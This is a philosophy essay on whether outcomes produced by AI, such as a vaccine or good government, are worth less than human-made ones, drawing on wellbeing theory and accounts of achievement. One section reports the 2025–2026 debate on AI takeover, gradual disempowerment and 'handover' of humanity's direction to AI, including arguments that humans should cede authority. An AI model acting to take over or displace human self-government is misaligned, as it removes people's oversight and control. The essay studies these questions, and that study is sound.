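# Do good outcomes lose value when humans did not bring them about?

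## The question and the ideas it depends on

Whether a good outcome is worth less when humans did not bring it about is a question in value theory, the part of philosophy that studies what is good and why. Philosophers have long argued about parts of this question, such as whether achievement makes a life go better or whether a people gains anything by governing itself. These parts have become a single practical question because AI now does work that only people could do before.

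Suppose a disease kills children every year. In one version, human researchers find a vaccine after twenty years. They test candidates that fail, lose their funding and win it back, and train the students who finish the job. In the other version, an AI designs the same vaccine within a year, and technicians manufacture it to specification. A child who gets the injection has the same protection either way. Is anything worse about the second version?

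The second version is better because it prevents nineteen years of deaths. The vaccine case therefore raises two questions, which are whether it matters at all who found the vaccine and how many years of protection, if any, people should give up to find it themselves. Isolating the first question requires a comparison in which the results are the same.

### Two worlds with the same goods

We can compare two imagined civilizations. In the human-made world, people cured the diseases, worked out the physics, composed the music and built fair institutions. In the AI-made world, which resembles what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a solved world, AI did all this and humans live among the results. Both worlds turn out well by stipulation, so the comparison leaves out safety and the correction of mistakes, the usual reasons for keeping humans in charge.

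We cannot test whether one world is better by assuming that the two are equal in wellbeing. Suppose that achievement, which the philosopher Gwen Bradford defines as a difficult process that competently causes a product, is part of what makes a life go well. People in the AI-made world may still climb mountains and learn the violin, but they did not cure anything, so they have less achievement. Let *M* stand for the goods that we can describe without saying who produced them, and *A* for the goods that we cannot, such as having discovered a vaccine. If wellbeing is *M* + *A* and the AI-made world has less *A*, it needs more *M*, such as extra pleasure, to reach the same total. That extra *M* would hide the loss that the comparison was meant to expose. The only other way to keep the totals equal is to assume from the start that *A* is worth nothing.

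The remedy is to hold *M* fixed and leave the total open. *M* contains the matched goods, which are health, pleasure, knowledge, art and justice in the same amounts in both worlds.

Some goods fit this description better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's long list of goods. Health, beauty and friendship are easy to match. So is knowledge, if it means understanding a theorem rather than having proved it. Pleasure can match in amount but not in source, since nobody in the AI-made world has the pleasure of having cured the disease. Justice can match as a fair distribution of benefits and burdens, but not as self-government. Power, freedom and self-expression, which are also on Frankena's list, are hard to match because one cannot say whether a world contains them without saying who does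 what in it.

### What makes a life go well

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to things like money that are good only as a means. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) notes that every plausible ethical view gives wellbeing some weight. The standard division of theories of wellbeing into three families comes from Derek Parfit in 1984, though philosophers have since criticized it, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* proposes a more expansive one.

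Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their duration and intensity, and John Stuart Mill added that some kinds are better than others. For a hedonist, the AI's vaccine is better if the suffering it prevents in nineteen years outweighs the satisfaction the researchers miss, which it almost certainly does. A follower of Mill might rank the pleasures of research above ordinary comforts, which would narrow the gap but not obviously close it. A simple hedonist must say that people are equally well off in the two worlds, because the amount of pleasure is the same in both.

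On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. What they want must really happen, so feeling satisfied is not enough. A parent who wants the disease gone gets that from either vaccine, and sooner from the AI's. But a virologist who wants to be the one who finds the vaccine gets that only in the human version. In the larger case, if people in the AI-made world grow up with no wish to cure diseases or run institutions, they have no frustrated wishes, so on this theory they have lost nothing.

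That may not be a comfort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes an orphan raised from early childhood to be a monk. He is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, but declines because he has no idea what such a life would be like. His desire is satisfied, yet he might have been better off outside. Some desire theorists answer that a person's well-being depends on what they would want if fully informed. The same answer would apply to people who had never known a society run by humans, and nobody can say with confidence what they would want if they had known one.

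Objective-list theorists hold that several things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a life go better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. If achievement is on the list, the virologist's life is worse in the AI version even if she never minds. Critics find this elitist, since it implies that people are missing something they do not want. One reply is a hybrid view on which the listed items benefit only those who welcome them. A virologist who is simply relieved that the disease is gone would then have lost less, or nothing.

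Perfectionism cuts across the three families because it is a theory of why things are good for people. Following Aristotle, perfectionists hold that a good life consists in developing and exercising characteristic human capacities. On this view, twenty years of reasoning and persistence are good for the researchers apart from the vaccine, while receiving an injection exercises no capacity.

None of these theories can answer the question alone, though hedonism comes closest. A desire theorist still has to find out what people want, and an objective-list theorist has to show that achievement belongs on the list and how much it matters compared with the other items.

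### Value for its own sake, and value for someone

A thing has instrumental value if it is good because of what it leads to, and final value if it is good for its own sake. We can tell them apart by repeatedly asking "why is that good?" A vaccine is good because it prevents a disease, and preventing the disease is good because the disease kills children and makes them suffer. Eventually we reach something that is good for its own sake.

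Human involvement has instrumental value. A twenty-year research programme trains scientists, and its failed candidates may be useful elsewhere. But the two worlds being compared already match in benefits of that kind. The open question is whether human involvement is ever good in itself.

In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) distinguish final value from intrinsic value, which they define as value that depends only on a thing's internal properties. Two vials of the same vaccine are chemically identical whoever discovered it, so having a human discoverer is not an internal property of either. If only internal properties could give a thing final value, the vaccine's origin could not affect its final value. The origin could still affect the final value of something larger, such as a history in which people struggle with a disease and beat it. That history includes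 their efforts, and someone might value the whole of it for its own sake.

What is good for someone also differs from what makes a world better. The encyclopedia's entry on well-being illustrates this with a world that contains a single Vermeer painting and nobody to look at it. If that world has any value, it is not value for anyone. Conversely, a villain's good health is good for the villain, but one may doubt that it makes the world better.

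The distinction matters because of welfarism, the view that wellbeing is the only value. A welfarist who thinks the AI-made world is worse has to show that some lives in it go worse. Someone who rejects welfarism can say that the world is worse because humanity did not make its own history, even if no life in it goes worse. That position has to be defended, since many people find it hard to see why something should matter if it makes nobody's life better or worse.

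### Three complaints that sound alike

Someone who says the AI-made world would be worse may mean that the outcomes themselves are worth less. On this view, the AI's vaccine is worth less than the researchers' vaccine. This is hard to believe of vaccines, since people want them for protection and both give the same protection. It is easier to believe of a painting or a constitution.

Another person may think that every outcome keeps its full value but that something else is missing. On this view, the vaccine is just as good, but the world lacks a long effort that succeeded, and the researchers lack what would have been the main accomplishment of their lives.

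People may also feel worse without anything of value being missing. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes a sense of loss that kept returning through the autumn. It came back, for example, when Zhou watched a friend set a speedrun record for a video game he had never run, after a couple of days of prompting Anthropic's model Claude. Such a feeling is ambiguous evidence, because it may be a response to a real loss or may itself be the only loss.

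We can tell these complaints apart by changing the story. If a harmless drug removed all feelings of uselessness, that should satisfy people who object to those feelings, but not people who think an accomplishment is missing. If the displaced researchers instead succeeded at some other difficult and worthwhile project, that would partly replace the missing accomplishment, but it would not answer someone who thinks a work is worth less when no human made it. Because the two worlds contain the same amount of pleasure, unhappiness about AI cannot by itself make the AI-made world worse. Such unhappiness can matter a great deal in the real world, where the amounts of pleasure may differ.

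### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Much writing about the loss of human control treats it as a route to disaster. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) gives terms for discussing the loss itself. Humans suffer domination when AI systems hold illegitimate power over them, incapacitation when they can no longer build flourishing lives, and disenfranchisement when they no longer influence the shape of civilization. Bales mostly leaves open whether each of these is bad. That question is hard to answer for the AI-made world because its people can be disenfranchised while they flourish.

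Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that humans could reach that condition without any AI seizing power. As AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, institutions need people less and have weaker reasons to serve them. That part of the argument concerns bad results, but they also count the loss of power to direct society's resources as an enormous loss of human potential, even if quality of life does not fall. A later paper, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), likewise treats as a distinct endpoint a future in which humans might stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose influence over where civilization goes.

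In the autumn of 2026 the argument moved from research papers to the heads of AI companies. It centered on "handover", the idea that humanity should entrust its direction to a sufficiently capable and benevolent AI. Teslo wrote in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that people in such a future would live comfortably in a civilization they no longer steered, and that many in San Francisco considered this one of the better outcomes. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in a Harvard lecture against what he called a silent consensus that AI will displace humans in running society. He said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

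Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, then reported that some employees of Anthropic, which develops Claude, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. They argue that if an AI has proved better than any human at curing disease and averting disasters, it is unreasonable and perhaps wrong for humans to keep making the decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both defended human agency, though neither named Anthropic.

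Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the report's account of his views the same day. He says in Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026) that a society must not give up its legitimacy or its power to govern itself "at the altar of efficiency or security". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, judged this consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, but Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover.

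Amodei's public view, whatever he thinks privately, bears directly on the two worlds. He compared rule by AI with autocracy and held that faster or more efficient decisions would not justify either. Mills also records an earlier remark, about agency rather than results, that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse. Yet Amodei distinguishes between AI that governs a society and AI that completes a whole task. One of his examples of a task is designing a cancer drug, which is nearly the vaccine case, and he welcomes what automation could do there. A person can consistently accept the AI's vaccine and refuse the AI's government, but only if they think it matters who makes the laws in some way that doesn't apply to who makes the medicine.

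## The view that only the outcome counts

The simplest way to treat the AI's medicine and the AI's government alike is to say that who does a thing never matters in itself. On this view, the AI-made world is no worse than the human-made world, because everything worth having is present in both. People who hold this view can still admire the researchers who spent twenty years on a vaccine. They think the effort was worth making because children were dying and nobody had a quicker way to help them.

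One argument for the view is that if only wellbeing matters (welfarism), and wellbeing is only enjoyment (hedonism), then neither world is better, because people enjoy their lives equally in both.

In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), Roger Crisp defends hedonism as a theory of what is good for a person. This theory leaves open whether something like beauty could make a world better without being good for anyone. In *Reasons and the Good* (2006), Crisp mostly answers this question by arguing that every ultimate reason for action comes from wellbeing.

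Fletcher (2007), in *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution*, tests that claim with two worlds that contain equal numbers of virtuous and vicious people. In the first, the virtuous have a wellbeing of 110 and the vicious 100. In the second, these levels are reversed. The totals are the same, yet there seems to be more reason to bring about the first. If so, it matters who has the wellbeing as well as how much there is. Anyone who thinks it also matters who made a world's history still has to argue for that, but welfarism is not secure enough to exclude the idea without argument.

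### Why accomplishment seems valuable

Hedonism implies that a great novelist is no better off than someone who gets the same experiences from a machine. Crisp knows that this sounds wrong to most people, and he tries to explain their reaction in a way that a hedonist can accept.

His explanation begins with the fact that people usually enjoy accomplishing things. A researcher who finds a vaccine enjoys much of the work and looking back on it, so we can easily credit the accomplishment with value that belongs to the enjoyment. Valuing accomplishment for its own sake is also useful, because people absorbed in a project often enjoy themselves, while people who aim directly at pleasure tend to get less of it (the paradox of hedonism). A hedonist can therefore recommend caring about accomplishment, much as a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can recommend a rule against lying.

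Crisp then asks where the attitude came from. Hunter-gatherers who brought back more food probably received a larger share of it, along with esteem and status, and children learn their values from the people around them. Fletcher quotes the 2006 book, where Crisp wonders whether valuing accomplishment is "a kind of collective bad faith" that began with our distant ancestors.

If Crisp is right, people in the AI-made world who climb mountains for the sake of it are living as a hedonist would advise. But people who mourn that nobody there cured a disease are applying a good rule of thumb to a case it does not fit. The rule helped when people had to find their own food, and it still helps when it leads to enjoyment, but people in the AI-made world already have food and enjoy their lives as much as they would if humans had provided it.

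Explaining why people believe something does not show that it is false, and Crisp concedes that his explanation alone does not refute the value of accomplishment. Fletcher's main objection is that the same explanation applies to pleasure. Early humans who felt pleasure in eating, mating and learning about their surroundings were more likely to survive and reproduce, and groups that valued pleasure also had an advantage. If such an origin casts doubt on the value of accomplishment, it should cast the same doubt on the value of pleasure.

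Crisp treats pleasure and accomplishment differently because pleasure seems to him to depend less on what other people think. He says that all human beings have sought pleasure and avoided pain, whereas some cultures have lacked the individualism he connects with accomplishment. But evolution would tend to make some attitudes widespread whether or not they were correct. Crisp thinks that the evolutionary origin of another very widespread attitude, favouring one's own family, gives us reason to doubt it.

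A hedonist could say instead that anyone with a toothache knows it is bad without having to learn this from a tribe. Pain does differ from failure in this way, and the difference gives us more confidence that pleasure and pain matter, but no reason to think that nothing else does. The origin story therefore does little to support hedonism over a view that values both pleasure and accomplishment.

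In another test, Crisp imagines a woman who writes a great novel and makes scientific advances but enjoys none of it. It is hard to believe that this life is good for her. The case counts against the view that accomplishment benefits people however they feel about it, but not against the hybrid view that it benefits only those who welcome it, since she does not welcome hers. On the hybrid view, a virologist who loves her work could still benefit from what she accomplishes.

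Crisp also addresses consequentialists directly. On their theory, he argues, "what matters is what happens, not who brings it about", so they should be wary of valuing the fact that a person brought something about. But when human researchers find a vaccine, the fact that they found it is also part of what happens. A consequentialist can count it as part of the outcome and then ask how much it is worth. Crisp's argument rules this out only if we already assume that an outcome consists solely of the matched goods.

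### What the patient gains

Another argument for the AI's vaccine, which does not depend on hedonism, is that vaccine research is meant to protect people, and a child gets the same protection from either vaccine. A researcher who is disappointed that the AI developed the vaccine first seems to have been thinking about herself. To wish that the AI had waited is to wish that children had stayed at risk so that she could be the one to save them.

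This is a very good argument against delay, but a weaker argument that the researcher has lost nothing. The child's indifference shows only that the child loses nothing. Health is the same in both of the worlds being compared, so no child has to wait, and someone who prefers the human-made world is not asking patients to give up anything.

The charge of selfishness also involves confusing what benefits a person with what she cares about. In a Tanner lecture, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that a person's own wellbeing plays surprisingly little role in her rational thinking. A good virologist thinks about the virus, not about how beating it would improve her life. By her own standards, then, the AI's success is excellent news. But her life may still have gone better if she had succeeded, even though she never aimed to improve it. Similarly, someone who pursued friendship only for personal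 benefit would be a poor friend, but friends may still benefit from friendship.

The argument seems weakest when the person who acts is also the person who benefits. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji, 2018) discusses Gwen Bradford's comparison between climbing Everest and taking a helicopter to the top. Both people reach the summit, but being on a summit is worth little, and the climber would not want a helicopter ride in place of the climb.

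Still, the argument does apply to some cases where the person who acts is also the one who benefits. A virologist who catches the disease she studies gets the same protection from the AI's vaccine as from her own. The argument also fails in some cases where the two people differ, since a widow who receives a letter of condolence may care a great deal who wrote it. Whether the argument applies depends on whether we can fully describe the benefit without saying who acted. We can do that for immunity to a virus but not for having climbed a mountain.

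Citizens benefit from low crime and fair courts no matter who provides them. But if they also benefit from governing themselves, an AI cannot give them that benefit by governing them well. Someone who defends AI government by pointing to the people it helps therefore has to show that good laws and services are all that citizens get out of government. Someone who defends vaccines developed by an AI does not have to show anything similar, which is one reason to accept medicine from an AI but refuse to be governed by it.

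### Effort as a cost

People usually treat effort as something to avoid. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) use the term effort discounting for the tendency to value a thing less the more effort it requires. On this view, the twenty years of research were a burden. We praise the researchers for taking it on because the vaccine could not be made with less work, and once an AI can produce it in a year, the view implies that spending twenty years on it is a waste.

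John Stuart Mill argued along these lines against Thomas Carlyle, who wanted freed slaves in the West Indies forced to work because he saw work as the great human duty. In *The Negro Question* (1850), Mill replied that "There is nothing laudable in work for work's sake." He thought that even when people do humanity the greatest service, the worth lies in the service and in the will to render it. He answered Carlyle's "gospel of work" with a "gospel of leisure", because he thought people whose lives are filled with labour cannot develop the finer parts of their nature.

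Russell likewise wrote in *In Praise of Idleness* that the belief that work is virtuous does immense harm. Like Crisp, he gave an account of where the belief came from, blaming the hereditary rich, who preached the dignity of labour to keep the poor contented.

Mill's argument does not cover all work, however. By "labour" he meant exhausting and stupefying toil, not what writers and thinkers do. Vaccine research involves both kinds of work. If an AI took over the repetitive laboratory work, researchers would have more of what Mill wanted for people, but they would lose some of it if the AI also did the thinking.

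The same distinction appears in the recent debate about effort. Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, argues against the claim that a success does more for a person's welfare the more productive effort goes into it. Suppose you could do some very easy sums with either pencil and paper or a calculator, and would be equally happy either way. The pencil takes more effort, so the claim implies that your life goes better if you use it, which is hard to believe. Similarly, if two authors' complete works are equally long and rewarding but one set comes in more volumes, the extra trips to the library don't make its reader better off.

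Portmore accepts that the easy way is not always best. He thinks it can be reasonable to climb Everest without supplemental oxygen because doing so is more challenging and not merely more laborious. Hirji goes further and denies that achievement requires difficulty. A violinist who plays a very complex piece with ease after years of training has achieved something, and the ease is part of the achievement. Hirji also imagines William and Judith, equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William writes masterpieces, while Judith, who is kept at home with chores and married against her will, manages some middling sonnets. Her hardships make it impressive that she wrote at all, but she would have achieved more as a poet without them.

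Hirji thinks an achievement is valuable because it fully exercises a person's capacities. This explains what Judith missed, and why Hirji does not conclude that only the poems matter. One can therefore agree with Mill that toil is a burden and still think the AI-made world lacks something, because people can be spared toil without getting a chance to use their abilities.

In *Effort and Achievement*, von Kriegstein (2017) defends the value of effort itself. We admire people who work hard for a personal best in an amateur sport, even though the goal is trivial. He says that when we admire effortless success, we are admiring the ability, not the achievement. He and Hirji would describe the violinist differently, and it is not obvious who is right.

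People clearly praise effort even when it is not needed. *The Moralization of Effort* (Celniker, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) found, across eight studies with 5,502 participants, that people take displays of effort as a sign of moral character. A replication in Germany and Mexico, *Is it Worth the Hustle?* (2025), found that people judge those who try harder to be more moral even when the extra effort does not improve the result. In a passage quoted on the blog Ethical Psychology, Celniker and colleagues suggest that this habit helps people choose whom to cooperate with.

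Those findings concern how people judge the worker, and someone can think well of a hard worker while preferring the machine's product. Effort can also make people value the product itself more. Inzlicht and colleagues describe how people justify past effort by coming to like what they gained from it. A defender of the AI-made world could use this to explain why a researcher thinks her vaccine is special after twenty years of work. Like Crisp's story about hunters, though, this would explain the attachment without settling whether it is justified.

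### Wanting to do it oneself

Desire theorists do not need to decide whether accomplishment is valuable in itself. The handbook chapter *Desire-fulfillment theory* quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who held that a person's own wants and preferences are the ultimate criterion of what is good for that person. On this view, whether people lose anything when an AI finds the vaccine depends on what they wanted.

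Suppose a virologist, Ben, wants to make a particular discovery himself, and an AI makes it first. He is disappointed, but he would have been just as disappointed if a rival laboratory had made it. His colleague Chloe wanted human beings to make the discovery, so only her complaint is specifically about AI.

On a desire theory the loss could also fade, since later generations may never want to cure diseases themselves. The loss is harder to assess for people who already have this desire. Suppose Ben worked for ten years before the AI succeeded, and a year later he no longer minds. Portmore asks whether it matters how much someone wants a thing at the start, at the end or in between. Ben's loss has disappeared if only his present desires count, but not if the desires he had during those ten years count too.

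The philosopher Simon Keller moves away from desire theories by focusing on goals. As Portmore explains, a goal is something a person intends to bring about through their own efforts, and they achieve it only if those efforts help produce the result. Suppose you start a company to get rich, it goes bankrupt, and then an uncle dies and leaves you millions. You have the money you wanted, but it is a windfall, not an achievement. Portmore says the same of Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin, which came from carelessness about mould. If the AI succeeds while Ben is halfway through his research, Ben has a windfall too.

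Keller therefore rejects the view that only the outcome counts. But on his theory the loss is easy to make up for. He thinks achieving any goal, worthwhile or not, adds to a person's welfare, and adds more when it takes more productive effort. People in the AI-made world could do very well by setting themselves long, laborious tasks they were sure to complete. Counting enough jars of marbles could in principle add as much to Ben's welfare, as an achievement, as finding the vaccine would have.

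Few people will believe that. One response is to count only rational goals, as Scanlon does in other work that Portmore cites. Another is Raibley's view, in *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (2013), that it is good for people to realize the goals, activities and relationships they strongly and stably identify with. On either account, marbles are a poor substitute for medicine. How well people do in the AI-made world depends on whether they can find something else that they have good reason to pursue or that matters as much to them.

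## Achievement as part of a good life

Marbles seem a poor substitute for medicine, but a good one is harder to name because it depends on what makes a long and difficult project worthwhile. Gwen Bradford has the most developed answer. She thinks researchers who find a vaccine gain something of value besides the vaccine, and we can use her explanation of what they gain to judge how easily people in the AI-made world could get it elsewhere.

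### What counts as an achievement

In *Achievement*, a short essay on her 2015 book of the same name, Bradford begins by observing that every achievement has a process that leads to a product. The product can be a separate thing, such as a novel, or the activity itself, as when someone plays a piece of music. An acorn's growth into an oak also has a process and a product, but it is not an achievement, because the process has to be something a person does and has to be difficult.

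Bradford defines difficulty as effort, so what is difficult varies from person to person. Tying shoelaces is not an achievement for most adults, but it is for someone with one arm. As von Kriegstein (2016) explains in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, Bradford counts only effort above a certain intensity, because otherwise an undemanding activity that went on for long enough would be more difficult than an hour of exhausting work. She then asks whether there is enough of this intense effort for an activity of that kind, and a marathon requires more than a board game. Even a very complex activity, such as conversation in one's native language, is not difficult if it takes little effort.

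A person can also try very hard and succeed by accident. In *Failure*, Bradford imagines Charlie, who has never played golf and swings wildly while facing the wrong way. A bird catches the ball and drops it into the hole. Charlie has not achieved a hole-in-one, because he did not know what he was doing. Bradford therefore holds that achievement requires competent causation, which means that people must sufficiently understand how they are causing the product.

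*Succeeding Competently* (von Kriegstein, 2019) measures a person's competence at an activity as the share they hold of all the justified true beliefs someone could have about how the activity leads to its result. Each belief is weighted by how much of the causal chain it covers. For example, a driver's belief that her actions will get her home counts for more than her belief that moving her foot will press the pedal.

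A lottery win shows why Bradford needs this condition. Buying a ticket is a process, the prize is a product, and winning is exceptionally hard. But Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017) notes that the winner succeeded through luck rather than skill. Bradford also denies that winning is difficult, since people who call it difficult only mean that it is improbable. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, thinks Bradford does not have to deny that winning is difficult, because the lack of competence is enough to rule out an achievement.

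An achievement can involve some luck. The winner of a close race may have been lucky and still deserve the credit. Bradford says the same about the development of penicillin, although Portmore treated Fleming's discovery as a windfall. Bradford also doesn't think an achievement requires a goal. In her partly fictional version, Alexander Graham Bell invented the telephone while trying to make a hearing aid.

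### Why achievement is good

Bradford (2012), in *The Value of Achievements*, argues that the value of the product is not enough to explain the value of the achievement. That explanation seems natural for curing cancer, because the cure would be so valuable. But climbing Everest is also a great achievement, and so is running a record marathon, even though being across a finish line is worth nothing in itself.

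Bradford also compares two novelists, Smith and Jones, whose books are equally good. Smith has the usual frustrations of writing. Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, and finds the work agonizing. She thinks that Jones has achieved more. Since the books are equally good, she concludes that the difference comes from the difficulty.

Bradford explains the value of difficulty through perfectionism. On her account, the capacities that matter are those that nearly everyone exercises and can hardly avoid exercising, and that seem worth exercising. Perfectionists since Aristotle have included reason, and Bradford adds the will, by which she means the ability to exert effort. Doing something difficult exercises the will, and doing it competently exercises reason. An achievement combines the two in a single process, and she thinks this combination is worth more than the same amounts of effort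 and reasoning spent on separate things.

The product of an achievement still matters to some extent. Bradford distinguishes an achievement's essential value, which comes from will and reason, from its overall value, which includes the value of the product. Finding a vaccine can therefore be better overall than climbing Everest, even if both take the same effort and skill. But it is better because of the protection the vaccine gives, which does not depend on who found it.

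It is less clear whether achievement is always good for the achiever. Bradford (2016), in *Achievement, wellbeing, and value*, points out that people can sacrifice their wellbeing for an achievement, as Jones perhaps did. If the sacrifice was worthwhile, achievement may be good in some other way, for example as a source of meaning. People who reject welfarism could then count missing achievements against the AI-made world.

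### What the AI's vaccine lacks

The human version of the vaccine case meets all of Bradford's conditions. The research is the process and the vaccine is the product. The researchers work intensely for years, and by the end they understand a good deal about why this candidate works and why the earlier ones failed.

In the AI version, a process still leads to the same product, but it is not one that was difficult for humans and that they carried out competently. The technicians may do hard, skilled work, but they achieve the vaccine's manufacture, not its discovery. The person who asked the AI for a vaccine made very little effort. She believes that asking will produce a vaccine, and Bradford gives a lot of weight to beliefs like this one, which cover the whole causal chain. But she knows almost nothing about how the AI arrived at the design, so she has only a small share of the possible beliefs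 about the process. Perhaps the AI has achieved something, as Kieval argues that the program AlphaGo did when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but that would not be a human achievement.

The AI version therefore lacks twenty years in which people used their will and reason to find a vaccine. The size of this loss depends on what the researchers do instead. If they spend those years doing something equally difficult equally well, their lives contain just as much of what Bradford considers essential to achievement, but they lose nearly all of it if they spend the time watching television.

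Ben had worked for ten years when the AI succeeded. On Keller's theory, he has only a windfall. On Bradford's, he may also have a valuable achievement, because she thinks a difficult and competent attempt can be one even if it misses its goal.

In *Failure* she adds that failing can also be bad in itself. People often aim to do one thing rather than another. A runner who aims to run the whole marathon rather than stop and walk fails if she ends up walking. But if a tornado forces the officials to cancel the race, she has neither succeeded nor failed. Whether Ben has failed therefore depends on what he was trying to avoid. He has failed if he aimed to find the vaccine rather than be beaten to it. But if he aimed to find it rather than leave the disease without a vaccine, he is more like the runner whose race was cancelled, who neither succeeded nor failed.

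Bradford considers several views of how much success matters compared with the attempt, and says that no argument for any of them is close to decisive. She leans toward the view that the attempt has most of the value and success adds a little. Ben would then already have most of the value he could have gained from finding the vaccine. But on another view she describes, effort is worthless unless it succeeds, so Ben's ten years of effort were worth nothing.

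### Achievement without strain

Many of Bradford's critics think she gives effort too much weight. Her own example of a virtuoso is the violinist Jascha Heifetz, who plays Paganini's very difficult caprices effortlessly. She accepts that the performance is not an achievement for Heifetz, but only relative to other talented violinists, who would find it difficult. In *On Being Difficult*, von Kriegstein objects that none of those violinists gave the performance, so if it is not an achievement for Heifetz, it is not an achievement for anyone.

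Hirji argues that the achievement includes the performance, not just the practice, because a violinist who practised for years and then injured his wrist before the concert would have achieved less than one who got to play. Von Kriegstein makes a similar point about the footballer Lionel Messi. Some mediocre player has surely worked as hard as Messi did, but Messi has still achieved more. Von Kriegstein calls Bradford's account "oddly egalitarian" because it implies that people who try equally hard do equally difficult things, whatever their talent.

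He proposes two kinds of difficulty. Some tasks take intense effort from the person doing them, and others are tasks an average adult would probably fail. Carrying furniture downstairs is hard in the first sense, but most people can do it. Most people would fail at playing the caprices, so Heifetz has achieved something, though less than if it had also taken him great effort.

On this proposal, asking an AI for a vaccine is not difficult if an average person with the same AI could get one by asking, even though an average adult without the AI would certainly fail to produce one. Similarly, von Kriegstein does not think that a rich child does something difficult by buying an expensive car. Most people could not afford the car, but we should ask whether an average person with the same money could buy it.

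That answer is useful because von Kriegstein also rejects Bradford's account of competence. Someone who had read everything about driving but never been in a car would not be a competent driver. He suggests that people succeed competently when their actions make success likely and they chose those actions for that reason. By this standard, someone who asks a reliable AI for a vaccine is competent. She has not achieved much, but only because what she did was easy.

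In *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, Dunkle (2019) measures an achievement's value by how much effort an average person engaged in the same kind of activity would need to match it, compared with the effort they would need for an average result. The achiever's own effort does not count. In one of his examples, Helga, an established painter with a calm daily routine, completes a picture more easily than usual, and it starts a new movement. The picture took too little effort to be a valuable achievement for Helga on Bradford's account, but it is a great achievement on Dunkle's because most painters would have had to work extremely hard to equal it.

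Bradford could say that Helga's achievement was to become a painter who works with such ease. But Dunkle imagines another painter, Liam, who became just as patient and methodical, perhaps after a greater struggle, but has never painted anything as important. Helga still seems to have achieved more.

Dunkle also has a better answer to the problem of needless difficulty. If difficulty makes an achievement more valuable, it seems that a writer could make his essay a greater achievement by injecting himself with capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies burn, before he starts. Bradford replies that the pain would usually make him less competent, and that he has other reasons not to do it. But her account implies that he would achieve more if he could write just as well in pain. Dunkle's account doesn't imply this, because the writer's competitors do not inject themselves.

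Sometimes, though, a person's struggle does seem to matter. The guitarist Django Reinhardt lost the use of two fingers and still became one of the great jazz players. Dunkle answers that learning to play with two fingers was a different activity from ordinary practice, and may have been a greater achievement for that reason. But he thinks we should judge Reinhardt's music by the same standard as other guitarists' music, and that doing otherwise would be condescending.

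Dunkle's account has an awkward consequence if AI becomes an ordinary research tool. Suppose most vaccine researchers let an AI do the hardest thinking. The average effort in the field will fall, though slowly, because Dunkle also counts people who did similar work in the past. A researcher who refuses to use AI will then be much like the writer with capsaicin under his skin. She works harder than her competitors, but only because of an obstacle she chose, so the extra work adds nothing to her achievement. She could reply that unaided research is a separate activity with its own rules, since Dunkle accepts that arbitrary rules can make achievements valuable, as the rules of baseball do. But this would turn vaccine research into something like a sport.

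A similar debate concerns genetic enhancement, which critics say could diminish people's achievements. In *Ethics of Genetic Enhancement and Diminished Achievements*, Wongsamut defends Bradford's account in that context.

Hirji keeps Bradford's perfectionism but replaces difficulty with the requirement that an achievement test the limit of some capacity. The will is one such capacity, and creativity and physical ability are others. The source of an obstacle therefore matters. Most of the difficulty of climbing Everest is part of climbing and calls on the climber's strength and skill, whereas Judith's chores only keep her from writing poetry. On Bradford's account, the vaccine researchers' struggle to win back their funding adds as much to their achievement as an equally intense struggle with the science. On Hirji's, it tests their determination but not their ability as scientists.

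Bradford can answer that William's achievement has more overall value because his poems are better, even if Judith's has more essential value. Hirji replies that people can fully realize some abilities only by making a good product. Hirji gives the example of a talented scientist who fails to find the cure for a rare disease because a jealous colleague has contaminated her samples. The scientist may have tried as hard and reasoned as well as anyone could, but she has not fully realized her ability as a scientist.

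### Does perfectionism explain success?

The scientist with the contaminated samples also illustrates a more general problem with perfectionism. In *Perfection and Success* (*Ergo*, 2024), von Kriegstein argues that perfectionism does not satisfactorily explain why achievement is good. Bradford recommends perfectionism because it provides a single explanation for the various items on the objective list. Von Kriegstein replies that it does not explain achievement and knowledge well, though these are supposed to be its best cases.

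He argues that knowledge and achievement both require success, which exercising a capacity does not guarantee. Someone can reason well from misleading evidence and reach a false conclusion. Someone else can carry out an excellent plan with great effort and fail through bad luck. Both have exercised their capacities no less than a person who succeeded. If only the exercise matters, knowledge is no better than a reasonable mistake, and achievement is no better than a competent failure.

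Von Kriegstein gives the example of two equally outstanding women who apply to the same university in successive years with equally strong applications. The university accepts the first but rejects the second, only because it has set aside an unusual number of places for rowers in the second year. He thinks the first woman's life goes better in this respect, but finds it hard to believe that she has exercised any capacity more than the second.

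A perfectionist could accept that success adds nothing. Von Kriegstein considers this the best reply but sees a drawback, since few people would say that the Wright brothers' work would have been just as good for them if they had never managed to fly.

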